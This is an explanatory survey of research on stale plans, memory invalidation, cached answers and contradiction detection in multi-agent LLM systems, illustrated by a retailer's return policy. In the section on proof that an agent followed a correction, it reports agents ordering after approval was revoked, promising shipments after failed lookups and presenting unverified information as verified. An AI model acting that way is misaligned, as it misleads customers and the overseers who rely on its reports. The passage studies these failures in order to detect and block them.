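*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) examines plans that one agent writes and another carries out. In the paper's example, a planner reads requirement r3, to ship an order, and stores plan p3. The customer then cancels, which creates requirement r4. The shipping agent fetches the latest requirement, r4, and the latest plan, which is still p3 because nobody has written a new one. It follows the plan and ships the order.

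Three versions of the requirement matter here:

- *F* is the version from which the planner derived the plan.
- *C* is the version in the executing agent's local copy.
- *H* is the version that the requirement's owner currently holds.

An action is observation-current if *C* = *H* for every input it depends on, and derivation-current if *F* = *H* for every input. In the example, *C* and *H* are both r4 but *F* is r3, so the agent's plan is out of date even though its memory is current. Refreshing the memory again can't fix the plan, because that changes *C* but not *F*. An agent can also have a current plan and an out-of-date memory, if it receives a plan derived from r4 while its own copy is still r3.

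PlanFence, the system that Chen and colleagues propose, checks both conditions before a protected action such as a shipment:

1. The application lists the inputs that the action depends on and notes the agent's version of each (*C*).
2. PlanFence follows links stored with the plan back to those inputs (*F*). The links may pass through other records, such as a review of r3. If an input is missing, or two paths lead to different versions of it, PlanFence blocks the action.
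3. It asks each input's owner for the current version (*H*).
4. If *F* = *C* = *H* for every input, the action goes ahead. Otherwise PlanFence fetches any newer records and requests a new plan.
5. The new plan goes through the same check. If it fails, PlanFence blocks the action.

For the cancelled order, PlanFence finds that *F* is r3 while *C* and *H* are r4. The agent already has the current requirement, so it doesn't need to fetch anything. It replans from r4, and the new plan passes because it no longer ships the order.

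Allowing only one new plan prevents an endless loop, but fast-changing inputs can then stop the work altogether. If changes arrive at random at an average of λ per second and replanning takes δ seconds, the chance that none arrives during replanning is e<sup>−λδ</sup>. With one change per second and two seconds of replanning, this is 13.5%. In a simulation with these values, PlanFence completed 4 of 30 actions. Frequent changes to unrelated records did no harm.

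An input can also change after its owner has replied. This happened once in the simulations, about 9 milliseconds after the reply. An irreversible action may therefore need a lock as well.

### What the tests of PlanFence found

Chen and colleagues varied only the input to an existing validator, S-Bus, to find out what information such a check needs. S-Bus normally logs what an agent reads during a session and checks whether any of it has changed. When planning and action took place in the same session, it detected all 30 changes. After a handoff to a second agent, it detected 0 of 30, because that agent's session contained only the new requirement. When the application also supplied the input versions behind the inherited plan, S-Bus detected all 30. PlanFence, which gets these versions from the plan's own links, detected 29, and the remaining trial timed out during start-up.

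Chen and colleagues then ran 30 live workflows for reservations, order fulfilment and software deployment. Each had five agents, and the requirement changed once after planning. PlanFence completed all 30, as did a system that kept the links in a central store. Agents that checked only whether their memory was fresh acted on the old plan every time.

That comparison makes freshness checks look worse than they are, because those agents refreshed their memory only after choosing an action. In a later experiment, the executing agent received the new requirement before choosing and chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks. All 30 tasks still failed, because a later auditing agent had the old data and wrongly changed the result.

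An earlier set of 30 workflows without any checks may be closer to ordinary use. In 25 of them, the executing agent had the new requirement but an old plan. It followed the old plan and took the wrong action in 15 of these cases, and acted correctly in the other 10. A capable model can sometimes detect that a plan is out of date, but not reliably enough to be trusted with paying refunds.

### When to ask for the current version

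PlanFence contacts the owners just before an action. The alternative is to announce every change to every agent, so that the executing agent already knows the current versions. Let ρ be the number of changes per protected action, *N* the number of agents and *c*<sub>h</sub> the size of one announcement. Announcing then takes about ρ(*N* − 1)*c*<sub>h</sub> bytes per action. Asking takes about ν*d*(*c*<sub>r</sub> + *c*<sub>e</sub>), where *d* is the number of inputs, ν the number of rounds of checking, *c*<sub>r</sub> the fixed size of a query with its reply and *c*<sub>e</sub> the size of the version entry. Only the first amount grows with ρ, so asking takes less traffic when

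ρ > ν*d*(*c*<sub>r</sub> + *c*<sub>e</sub>) / ((*N* − 1)*c*<sub>h</sub>).

Delay follows a similar pattern but has a different threshold. Chen and colleagues measured it with five agents and one input per action, using delays recorded on AT&T's mobile network.

| Changes per action | Delay per action, announcing every change | Delay per action, PlanFence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms |
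| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms |

PlanFence therefore becomes faster than announcing changes somewhere between one and four changes per action. Chen and colleagues suggest announcing changes at rates up to one per action and using PlanFence above that. At exactly one change per action, PlanFence sent less data than announcing did (8.1 KiB against 11.6 KiB) but took longer, because the action has to wait for the owner's reply.

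Announcing changes less often saves time but is less safe. With one change per action, announcing at every second step instead of every step let 300 of 630 actions go ahead on outdated plans.

The retailer's return window might change once a year, with thousands of refunds in between, so announcing each change works better than checking before every refund. The stock of a popular shoe may change many times between two shipments, so it is better to check it just before acting. With either method, the plan must still record which versions of the facts it was based on.

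### Following the links forward

PlanFence starts with a plan and looks back at its inputs. MemTX, a different system from the MemTxn of the last section, starts with a retracted record and looks forward to everything derived from it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, have it treat each kind of derived record differently:

- It revokes conclusions.
- It quarantines summaries, customer profiles, index entries and shared copies until someone rebuilds them from valid sources.
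- It logs reversible actions as needing to be undone, and irreversible ones as "leaked".

In the MemTX example, a support agent concludes from a faulty lookup that an order qualifies for a refund, and the conclusion is copied into a customer profile. When someone retracts the conclusion, MemTX quarantines the profile and flags any refund already issued. It also holds back irreversible actions until a new conclusion has been checked.

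In 24 simulated refund episodes with each of five models, MemTX never allowed an irreversible action based on a wrong value. Eight alternatives did so in 12.5% to 50% of episodes. In a broader test of 90 cases, MemTX came first with four of the models and statistically tied for first with the fifth. Li and colleagues wrote the cases around the failures that MemTX is meant to prevent, so its lead might be smaller in other tests. Switching off the forward search lowered task success by about eleven percentage points. Revoking all derived records in the same way, instead of by type, barely changed the scores, but it loses the record of which actions need undoing.

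*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule that the system must withdraw every affected record before repairing any of them, so that agents don't keep using the old ones during the repair. The system then rebuilds the records in sequence, since a summary of a summary can't be rebuilt until the first one is ready. When the links were complete, it left no outdated record in use. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected records available.

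The drawback of withdrawing records is that many cannot be rebuilt. Even when Zhao and colleagues attempted every possible repair, they restored only 5.5% to 48.8% of the records that had looked repairable. For example, rebuilding a record may require a source that has been deleted.

Forward invalidation protects agents that do no checks of their own, such as an assistant that finds an old summary in a search. But it needs a service that tracks every derived record, and it can't reach a plan copied to a disconnected branch. A check like PlanFence's works wherever the plan is copied, as long as the agent can contact the owners, but anyone who skips the check can still use the old plan. The retailer could use forward invalidation for summaries and profiles, and still check a plan's inputs before paying a refund.

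### Missing links

Both approaches fail silently when a link is missing. If a planner used an exchange rate but the application didn't record it, PlanFence will not detect when the rate changes. Its guarantee depends on the links being complete and truthful and the owners answering honestly.

Even a small share of missing links can leave many affected records in use. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected records stayed in use, and when they deleted 5%, 61.8% did. These figures are close to what one would get if about 19 links all had to survive for a record to be reached, since 1 − 0.99<sup>19</sup> is 17% and 1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup> is 62%.

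Relying on the model to report its sources is risky. In one group of Li and colleagues' tests, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method failed every case with every model. MemTX failed with GPT-5.5 because the agent never declared where the content came from, so there was no link to check. In PlanFence, the application creates the links itself by logging each record it puts into the model's prompt. Some of those records will not have influenced the plan, which causes unnecessary replanning but not missed changes.

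For older records without links, a model can try to infer what depends on what. *TRACE* (2026) proposes many possible dependencies, then verifies each against the original observations before withdrawing anything. The method in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) lists the premises of a draft answer and labels each as valid, stale or unknown. Both can miss a dependency, so they are better as a supplement to recorded links than as a replacement.

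### Proof that an agent followed a correction

Even complete links between records don't show whether an agent obeyed a correction. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procurement agent that receives notice that the approval for an order has been revoked, but places the order anyway. It must then cancel the order by a deadline. The approval register is correct throughout, but it doesn't show whether the agent received the notice or cancelled in time.

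Yu and colleagues allow three verdicts: no violation, violation and undetermined. A successful cancellation that is still in force at the deadline means no violation. If the log contains no cancellation, the verdict is violation if the log covered every channel through which the agent could have cancelled, and undetermined otherwise.

They tested which evidence matters with 398 pairs of runs in which one run met a duty and the other violated it. From each pair they removed one kind of evidence:

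- whether the agent received the update
- which version its action relied on
- whether it had the authority to act
- whether the rules permitted an older version
- whether a repair was still in effect at the deadline

In 328 pairs (82.4%), the remaining records were identical, so no judge could have told the two runs apart. Restoring the evidence made it possible to tell the runs apart in 321 of these pairs. The five kinds of evidence are a good list of what to log, but the percentages don't measure how often ordinary logs are insufficient, because Yu and colleagues built the pairs around those five kinds.

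In 360 logs from existing collections, human annotators found 43 runs with violations and couldn't decide on 29 more. In 29 of the 43 runs, an agent made an unsupported assumption, such as promising a shipment after a failed stock lookup, and in 8 it presented unverified information as verified. The use of outdated records and all other kinds of violation together accounted for only 10 of the 47 violations found.

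Their own system, CAVERT, extracts this evidence from logs and can block an action before it takes effect. It judged 87.1% of 720 runs correctly, compared with 80.6% for a language model given the same rules. As a safeguard during tasks, it scored an average of 8.75 points higher than MemTX across four benchmarks. Tasks used about 25% more tokens and took five seconds longer with CAVERT than without a safeguard. CAVERT is less dependable when logs are poor. When the testers removed much of the evidence, it still reported no violation in 25 of 76 undetermined cases.

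### What a cached answer must store

Caching finished answers, as FD-RAG does, saves model calls, but the cache repeats outdated answers unless each one includes the information needed to withdraw it.

Zeng and Jin (2026) designed *FinCacheServe* for questions about company filings, which change when a company amends them. Adapted to the retailer, each cached answer would need:

- the question in a standard form, with its scope, such as the country, branch and type of product
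- the identifier and version of every source document, and a hash of every chunk in the prompt
- the tools used, their versions, their inputs and their results, such as a price lookup
- the model and its settings

The retailer should add the customer's access rights, or the cache could show one customer an answer drawn from another's documents.

The cache also needs a reverse index from each document to the answers that used it. When the returns policy goes from version 7 to version 8, a program looks up the answers based on version 7 and withdraws them. FinCacheServe compares versions again before it reuses an answer. This second check catches any answer that the model began writing under version 7 and the cache saved just after the withdrawal. It also helps if an invalidation message gets lost.

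A reverse index cannot identify which cached answers a new document makes outdated, because none of them depend on it yet. If an employee announces the 14-day rule in a separate memo, the old answers remain linked only to the old policy. FinCacheServe therefore also runs a search for the new request and compares the chunks it finds with those behind the cached answer. This works only if the search is up to date. A cached reply of "we have no rule on this" needs a fresh search most of all, since it may have no source document to track.

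In a test with 544 requests and frequent updates, FinCacheServe avoided 53% of model calls and served no answer based on outdated sources. When its withdrawal of old answers was switched off, it avoided just as many calls but served 126 outdated answers, the same number as a cache with expiry times. In a larger test of 2,230 requests, however, the cache with expiry times served only one outdated answer, so the benefit depends heavily on how often documents change.

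A cached answer's scope matters as much as its freshness. Zeng and Jin also tested 2,376 requests that closely resembled a cached one, most of which needed a new answer because the company, the period or some other detail differed. A cache that compared only meaning and document versions wrongly reused its answer in 87% of those cases, while FinCacheServe never did. At the retailer, a cache that ignored scope could apply the northern branch's 45 days to customers everywhere.

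A cached answer can be wrong even when the versions match. If the model misread the policy the first time, every customer who receives the cached answer will see the same mistake until the policy changes. Zeng and Jin treat accuracy as a separate matter that requires people to check answers against the sources.

Withdrawing an answer from the cache also doesn't help customers who have already read it. If the retailer logs the same source versions with each answer it sends, it can find everyone who received the "30 days" answer after 09:00 and write to them before they post their shoes.

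## Finding contradictions between stores and between answers

Version numbers and links between records show when an answer is out of date. They can't reveal that a staff note reading "returns: 60 days" contradicts a 14-day returns policy, because neither text derives from the other. To find that conflict, a program has to compare the claims in the two texts.

### Four return windows, six pairs

A detector first extracts claims from the documents and identifies which ones concern the same entity and attribute. It then selects pairs to compare and checks whether the claims' scopes and dates overlap and whether both claims can be true.

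The retailer's stores yield four claims: 14 days from version 8 of the policy, 30 days from the mobile assistant's copy of version 7, 45 days from the northern branch's rule and 60 days from the staff note. Extraction misses some claims. In a test by González and Díaz, a language model recovered 34 of 40 selected facts (85%), but only five of the nine about history. A contradiction can be detected only if both of its claims are extracted. At an 85% recovery rate, this would happen for only about 72% of contradictions if the misses are independent.

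Alignment means deciding whether "returns", "return window" and "refund period" are the same attribute. They may differ, since "refund period" could also mean the time the retailer takes to pay. González and Díaz's program only converts names to lower case and strips accents, so it treats "Spain" and "Kingdom of Spain" as separate. When González and Díaz matched records by meaning instead, they found counterparts for 24 of 27 selected records. Their program does not match by meaning, so this result shows roughly what a better one could achieve.

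Scope and dates come next. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, define a contradiction by two conditions: both clauses apply to at least one possible case, and nobody in that case could comply with both. Suppose a customer brings back a pair of shoes 20 days after buying them. A 14-day rule requires the shop to refuse and a 60-day rule requires it to accept, so the two conflict if both apply to that customer. The four claims form six pairs:

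| Pair | Scope | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 30 days | The same | Version 8 replaced version 7 at 09:00 | Stale copy: refresh it |
| 14 and 45 days | All shops; one branch | The same | No contradiction, provided the policy allows local exceptions |
| 14 and 60 days | Unknown for the note | Unknown for the note | Possible contradiction: ask the note's author |
| 30 and 45 days | All shops; one branch | The 30-day rule ended at 09:00 | Nothing to do once the copy is current |
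| 30 and 60 days | Unknown for the note | The 30-day rule ended at 09:00 | Compare the note with the 14-day rule instead |
| 45 and 60 days | One branch; unknown for the note | Unknown for the note | Possible contradiction if the author meant the northern branch |

The final judgement is a task called natural-language inference (NLI), in which a model classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither, which is called neutral. For example, "Customers have 14 days to return shoes" entails that they can return them on day ten, contradicts "all sales are final", and is neutral towards "we sell shoes in size 50".

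The staff note fits none of these labels well. It gives no scope, so the correct label is probably neutral, but a detector that discards all neutral pairs would lose the one pair that someone needs to check. The retailer would need another label for pairs with an unknown scope or date.

### Why similarity cannot detect disagreement

Two claims can have similar embeddings and still disagree, because embeddings mainly capture the topic. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two-digit numbers, like those in all four return windows, the average was 52.5%.

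Negation causes similar trouble. A single "not" can reverse a policy, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

Similarity still helps in choosing which pairs to compare. A collection of *n* claims has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,755 clauses form about 1.54 million. CLASH, which Sami and colleagues built for policy documents, compares each clause only with its 25 best matches, which leaves about 31,000 pairs.

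When a program extracts a clause from a document, it is often unclear what the clause is about. For example, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could concern holidays, overtime or purchases. CLASH therefore has a language model write a one-sentence explanation of the clause and adds it to the start of the clause before computing the embedding. This raised the share of contradictions found among the first 20 results from 74% to 98% in regulations from the University of South Florida, but only from 80% to 81% in a local government's policies.

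CLASH also has the model invent a sentence *h* that would contradict the clause *c*. It then ranks each candidate *x* by

½ cos(*c*, *x*) + ½ cos(*h*, *x*),

where cos is the similarity of two embeddings. In the local government's policies, this raised the share from 81% to 88%. It helped most when the contradicting clause used different vocabulary.

### Language models as detectors

*Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) is an early test of language models on this task. It used Claude 3 Sonnet to plant contradictions in sets of documents, then asked four models from the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families whether each set contained one. Claude 3 Sonnet did best, with 71% of its answers correct when it was told to think step by step. Since 62.5% of the sets contained a contradiction, always answering yes would have beaten six of the eight combinations of model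 and prompt.

The results varied by type of contradiction:

- **Between two documents:** the easiest type. Llama 3.3 70B detected 89% of these.
- **Conditional:** two documents are compatible until a third rules out the combination. In one example, a family always spends its winter holiday in the tropics, skis every winter, and takes only one holiday a year. Models generally did worse on these, but the labels are doubtful, as human annotators saw a contradiction in only 17 of 40 examples.
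- **Within one document:** generally the hardest type, with detection rates from 0.6% to 46%.

These figures are mainly of historical interest, because later models do much better. Sami and colleagues planted 100 contradictions in the local government's policies and 50 in the university's regulations. GPT-5 mini screened the candidate pairs and kept every plausible contradiction. GPT-5.1 then judged each remaining pair, either from the two clauses alone or with the five clauses before and after each.

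| Collection | Contradictions planted | Clauses alone | With surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | 100 | 81 found, 29 false alarms | 76 found, 5 false alarms |
| University | 50 | 43 found, 29 false alarms | 43 found, 6 false alarms |

The surrounding text helps because policies often state a general rule in one clause and its exception in the next. Giving the model search tools to find more evidence made the results worse. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, GPT-5.1 with surrounding text reached 0.840 and 0.869. A conventional NLI model, which is given only the two clauses, reached 0.611 and 0.469. It missed nearly all contradictions about deadlines or who has authority.

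The false-alarm counts are probably slightly too low, because Sami and colleagues excluded cases where CLASH matched a planted clause with the wrong partner, treating them as a side effect of the planting.

CLASH did worst on contradictions between documents, the type that Gokul and colleagues had found easiest. In the local government's policies, the models found 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. This is probably because Gokul and colleagues gave the model all the relevant documents, whereas CLASH must first find the second clause, which is often worded differently. GPT-5.1 also rejected 16 real contradictions in these policies, mostly because it classified the two clauses as covering different situations. That reasoning is correct for the northern branch's 45 days, but it could also lead a model to wrongly accept the staff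 note.

CLASH also found five contradictions that nobody had planted. In one, a university regulation lets the university dismiss employees who lack permanent status "without the right to grieve such action", while another lets them file a grievance if the university misapplies a regulation. In 27 volumes of personnel policy from the US Department of Defense, votes by four models and a manual check reduced 30 candidates to two real conflicts. In one of these, one volume gives people on a reemployment list priority over military spouses in hiring, while another requires managers to choose the spouse if he or she is among the best qualified.

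Giving a model a long prompt does not replace comparing texts in pairs. When Sami and colleagues gave Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick whole documents, the models found over 90% of the internal contradictions but raised seven to eight false alarms for each one. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, explain why such tasks get harder so quickly. Finding one fact in 100 documents takes at most 100 checks, but finding every contradiction can take 4,950, one for each pair. They trained a small model separately on each of 22 tasks. As the text grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's average score fell from 0.851 to 0.511 on the ten tasks that require comparing documents with one another, but only from 0.910 to 0.788 on the other 12.

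Checking pairs misses conditional contradictions. For example, "these boots are on sale", "sale items are not returnable" and "customers can return these boots" conflict only when taken together. Checking every group of three in a set of 20 documents would take 1,140 comparisons, instead of the 190 needed for pairs.

### Most alerts can be false

Contradictions are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a federation has 10,000 candidate pairs, 100 of which are real contradictions, and a detector flags 96% of the real ones (its recall) and 5% of the other pairs (its false-positive rate). It finds 96 contradictions and raises 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false alarms, so only 96 of its 591 alerts, or 16%, are correct.

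This share is the detector's precision. If π is the proportion of pairs that are real contradictions, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

For half of the alerts to be correct in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1%.

A high precision in a published test can be misleading if contradictions are rarer in actual use. In the study by Gokul and colleagues, 95% of Claude 3 Sonnet's alerts were correct, but well over half of the document sets contained a contradiction. Its recall was 57%, and its published scores imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. At the same rates, if only one set in a hundred had contained a contradiction, about one alert in ten would have been correct.

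Choosing candidate pairs before checking them reduces false alarms. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 77,000 false alarms if it checked all 1.54 million pairs in the local government's policies. CLASH's screening left 214 false alarms and 92 of the 100 planted contradictions. Checking the remaining pairs with their surrounding text cut the false alarms to 5, but also reduced the planted contradictions found to 76.

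A second check works best if it adds information, such as the surrounding text. Asking the same model the same question again adds little. In *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), a language model judged whether one statement followed from another five times in each of 111 checks, and all five verdicts were identical in about 86% of the checks. Such agreement shows that the model is stable, but not that it is right, because a model that mistakes the northern branch's rule for a contradiction may do so all five times.

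Wikipedia is a real example of the base-rate problem. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 random facts from the English edition and had their system, CLAIRE, search the rest for conflicting evidence. It flagged 44 facts, and a manual check confirmed 23. They estimate that at least 3.3% of facts contradict another fact in Wikipedia, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. This per-fact rate is far higher than the rate for random pairs would be, because each fact could conflict with any of millions of others.

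Semnani and colleagues also built a benchmark of 955 facts, about a third of them inconsistent. Given one inconsistent and one consistent fact from its test portion, CLAIRE ranked the inconsistent one as more suspicious about 75% of the time. Causes of false alarms included different people with the same name, rounded numbers, translated titles and undated facts, all of which would also appear in a company's documents. A detector that isn't reliable enough to act alone can still be useful, however. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

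The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed contradiction would do. For safety notices, the retailer could accept six alerts for every real conflict, but the same rate for listings of office hours would waste staff time. MELD, the system for merging claims, also needs such thresholds.

A store can contain contradictions even when there are no alerts. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) describes a method that removes claims until no known conflict remains. If the model that judges the claims can make mistakes, the method guarantees only that the conflicts the model found have been resolved.

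### The Hierarchical Consistency Framework

González and Díaz's audit, which they call the Hierarchical Consistency Framework, examines the documents, the retrieved passages and the answer separately. For the documents, it builds a fact index that lists, under each entity and attribute, every value and the document it came from. The retailer's entry for "shoes, return window" would be

(policy, 14 days), (northern rule, 45 days), (staff note, 60 days).

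An entity-attribute pair counts as conflicted if two documents give different values for it. The overall score, the Inter-Document Consistency Degree (IeDCD), is the share of pairs without a conflict:

IeDCD = 1 − (conflicted entity-attribute pairs) / (all entity-attribute pairs in the index).

In one test collection, 58 of 882 pairs were conflicted, for a score of 0.93. The score doesn't measure how serious the conflicts are. If the return window were the only conflict among 882 pairs, the retailer would score 0.999, even though customers ask about returns every day. Pairs that occur in only one document can't conflict but still count in the denominator, so adding unrelated documents raises the score.

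The list of conflicting documents is more useful, though it needs checking. The index has no field for scope, so it would flag the northern branch. It would also flag "14 days" and "two weeks" as different values, because the program compares them as text.

González and Díaz put the same 25 questions to four small collections on physics, medicine, history, geography and biology. Ten questions asked about facts they had altered in some documents, ten asked about unaltered facts, and five required combining several facts. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it fitted the question and the retrieved passages, with deductions for contradictions.

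| Collection | Documents | IeDCD | Mean answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Clean documents and altered copies | 10 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Badly structured documents | 5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| All of these, plus altered and badly structured copies | 20 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The largest collection had the most conflicts, but its answers scored higher than those from the ten-document collection. A store's overall consistency therefore doesn't determine how consistent the evidence for a particular answer will be.

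An assistant can answer correctly even when the passages it retrieves contradict each other. Asked when Louis XVI was executed, the assistant correctly answered 21 January 1793, but another retrieved passage gave 28 January. The answer scored only 0.41, and the explanation mentioned the conflicting date. The same thing happened with the speed of light, the height of Aconcagua and the duration of treatment with statins. A test that only compared answers with a reference would have given all four full marks.

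The assistant may have answered these correctly because its model had learned the facts in training, a possibility González and Díaz did not test. A model can't have learned a return window that changed this morning. If its prompt contains both 14 and 60 days and it answers 14, the answer is correct, but a slightly different question might put the staff note first and produce 60. The conflict needs fixing before any customer gets a wrong answer.

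The evidence for the framework is still limited. González and Díaz tested it on their own platform, Mentomy, and one human evaluator compared the 100 answers with the reference answers. The same model extracted the facts, wrote the answers and scored them, and each question was run only once per collection. Nobody independently checked the answer scores, so the rates of false alarms and missed conflicts are unknown.

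### Testing what users see

To measure how often customers get different answers, the retailer has to question its assistants, because a detector that compares stores can't show this. For example, asking each of four assistants 50 questions, with five wordings per question and four repeats per wording, would give 4,000 answers. Every question should start a new conversation with the same access rights, and no relevant record should change during the test.

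Each question also needs an expected answer for each scope. The northern branch's assistant should answer 45 days, so counting this as disagreement would penalise a correct answer. It is better to compare only assistants that ought to agree, and to report separately how many answers are correct, because they could all give the same wrong answer.

The rewordings must have the same meaning, so "How long do I have to return shoes?" can't be paired with "Can I return shoes after three weeks?" In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rejected paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, then used a language model and an NLI model to check that the meaning was the same. Human annotators examined about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

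To compare the answers, a program should extract the number of days and any conditions from each. Embedding similarity would again be misleading. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured an average similarity of 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to paraphrases, across 42 models. This suggests the responses were similar in content, but they could still have contained different figures.

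The retailer can then compare variation within and between assistants. Let *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*v*) be the probability that assistant *i* gives the value *v* when someone asks a question in a randomly chosen wording. Two separate answers from assistant *i* agree with probability

*W*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*v*)²,

and one answer from each of the assistants *i* and *j* agree with probability

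*B*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*v*) *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*v*).

The gap (*W*<sub>*i*</sub> + *W*<sub>*j*</sub>)/2 − *B*<sub>*ij*</sub> equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is zero only if the two assistants have the same probability of giving each value.

Suppose the website assistant answers 14 days 90% of the time and 30 days otherwise, while the mobile assistant does the reverse. Two answers from the same assistant match 82% of the time, but answers from different assistants match only 18% of the time, a gap of 0.64. This suggests a difference between the assistants, such as a stale copy. If both assistants answered 14 days half the time and 30 days the other half, customers who asked both would still get different answers half the time, but the gap would be zero. Synchronising the copies would probably not help, because each assistant's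 own answers vary.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of total variation that comes from which assistant answered. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports values from 0.04 to 0.49 for six models, depending on the measure, but cautions that six is too few for a precise estimate. Four assistants would also be too few, so it is better to report the gap in scores between each pair.

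### How much wording matters

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, without retrieval or random sampling. Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but this average hid many gains and losses on individual questions. Each answer counted as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For GPT-3.5 on one set of factual questions, using the most common result across all wordings instead of the result for the original wording lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. But these two results differed for 21.8% of the questions, and for 39.8% the wordings didn't all lead to the same result. Across all models and datasets, these shares were as high as 23% and 47%.

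Models also answer inconsistently on multiple-choice questions, though these leave less room for variation. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of questions, on average, across six wordings of each question. Newer models may be more consistent, so a retailer should measure its own assistants instead of relying on these figures.

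A formula can't replace such a test either. *Modeling Response Consistency in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Helmi, 2025) compares one agent that keeps all topics in a shared context with several agents that each have their own context. In its model, correct and incorrect statements arrive at random, and each context covers a limited period *M*. The Response Consistency Index calculated from these assumptions favours the shared context.

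That result largely follows from how Helmi defines the index. With two topics, no incorrect statements and an arrival rate of λ per topic, the index for the shared context is the probability that a statement on at least one topic has arrived, 1 − e<sup>−2λ*M*</sup>. For separate contexts, it is the probability that statements on both topics have arrived, (1 − e<sup>−λ*M*</sup>)². If λ*M* is 1, these are 0.86 and 0.40. Helmi didn't run language models or compare answers, so the index doesn't measure whether two users would get the same answer from assistants with shared or separate stores.

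### Separating the causes

If the assistants disagree, the retailer can repeat the test while holding more of the process constant.

| Run | Held constant | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | Nothing | Stores, retrieval and generation |
| Same store | All assistants search one snapshot | Retrieval and generation |
| Same passages | All assistants receive the same passages in the same order | Generation: the model, its instructions and random choices |

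*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* used a version of this method for a single assistant. On six datasets, giving the assistant the same documents for every paraphrase of a question removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several pieces of evidence, agreement rose from 48.2 to 69.7 out of 100. Better retrieval would therefore reduce disagreement, but much of it arose after the documents were retrieved.

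Suppose the website and mobile assistants disagree on 60% of answers as deployed, 25% when they use the same store, and 10% when they are given the same passages. Roughly 35 percentage points of the disagreement then come from the stores, 15 from retrieval and 10 from generation. The split is approximate because the causes interact. For instance, if a model's answers didn't depend on the passages it was given, differences between the stores wouldn't show up in those answers.

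To check for this, the retailer could add a run in which the passages contain an invented return window, such as 17 days. An assistant that still answers 30 days is not using the passages it receives, so refreshing its copy won't correct its answers.

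## Merging shared and local claims

Once the retailer has a list of conflicts between its stores, it has to decide what each should contain. The simplest method is last-writer-wins, which keeps the claim with the latest timestamp and discards the others. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) traces this method to a 1976 proposal by Johnson and Thomas for databases with duplicate copies. All copies that receive the same timestamped writes end up with the same value, but when two people change a record independently, one of the changes is lost.

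At the retailer, this could erase a valid local rule. Suppose the northern branch saved its 45-day window in March under the key "shoes, return window", and the policy team saved its 14-day rule under the same key. The 14-day rule has the later timestamp, so it replaces the 45-day window everywhere, even in the northern branch. Adding the branch's name to the key would prevent this.

A longer key doesn't protect official corrections, though. The southern branch lost its connection at 08:58 with the 30-day policy in its copy. Suppose an employee there fixes a spelling mistake in the policy at 09:30, and the system saves the whole record with a new timestamp. When the connection returns, the 09:30 record replaces the 09:00 one, and every store goes back to 30 days. A clock that runs an hour fast could cause the same error.

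### Version vectors

Version vectors record which other edits a person's copy already included when they made an edit, which a timestamp doesn't show. In *Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems* (1983), Parker, Popek and colleagues studied how to detect copies that diverge while a network is partitioned. *Who invented vector clocks?* (2023) credits them with the term "version vector".

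A version vector has one counter for each store, which goes up when someone edits the record there. With two stores, [7, 0] means seven edits in the shared store and none in the southern branch. Both copies of the record start at [7, 0], with a 30-day window. When the policy team changes the window to 14 days in the shared store, that copy's vector becomes [8, 0].

If the southern branch receives that change before its employee fixes the spelling, its copy becomes [8, 1] after the fix. Each number is at least as high as in [8, 0], so the branch's edit is later and can safely replace the shared copy. But if the branch is offline, the employee edits the old copy and produces [7, 1]. The shared copy now has the higher first number and the branch's copy has the higher second number, so the edits are concurrent, meaning neither editor's copy included the other's change.

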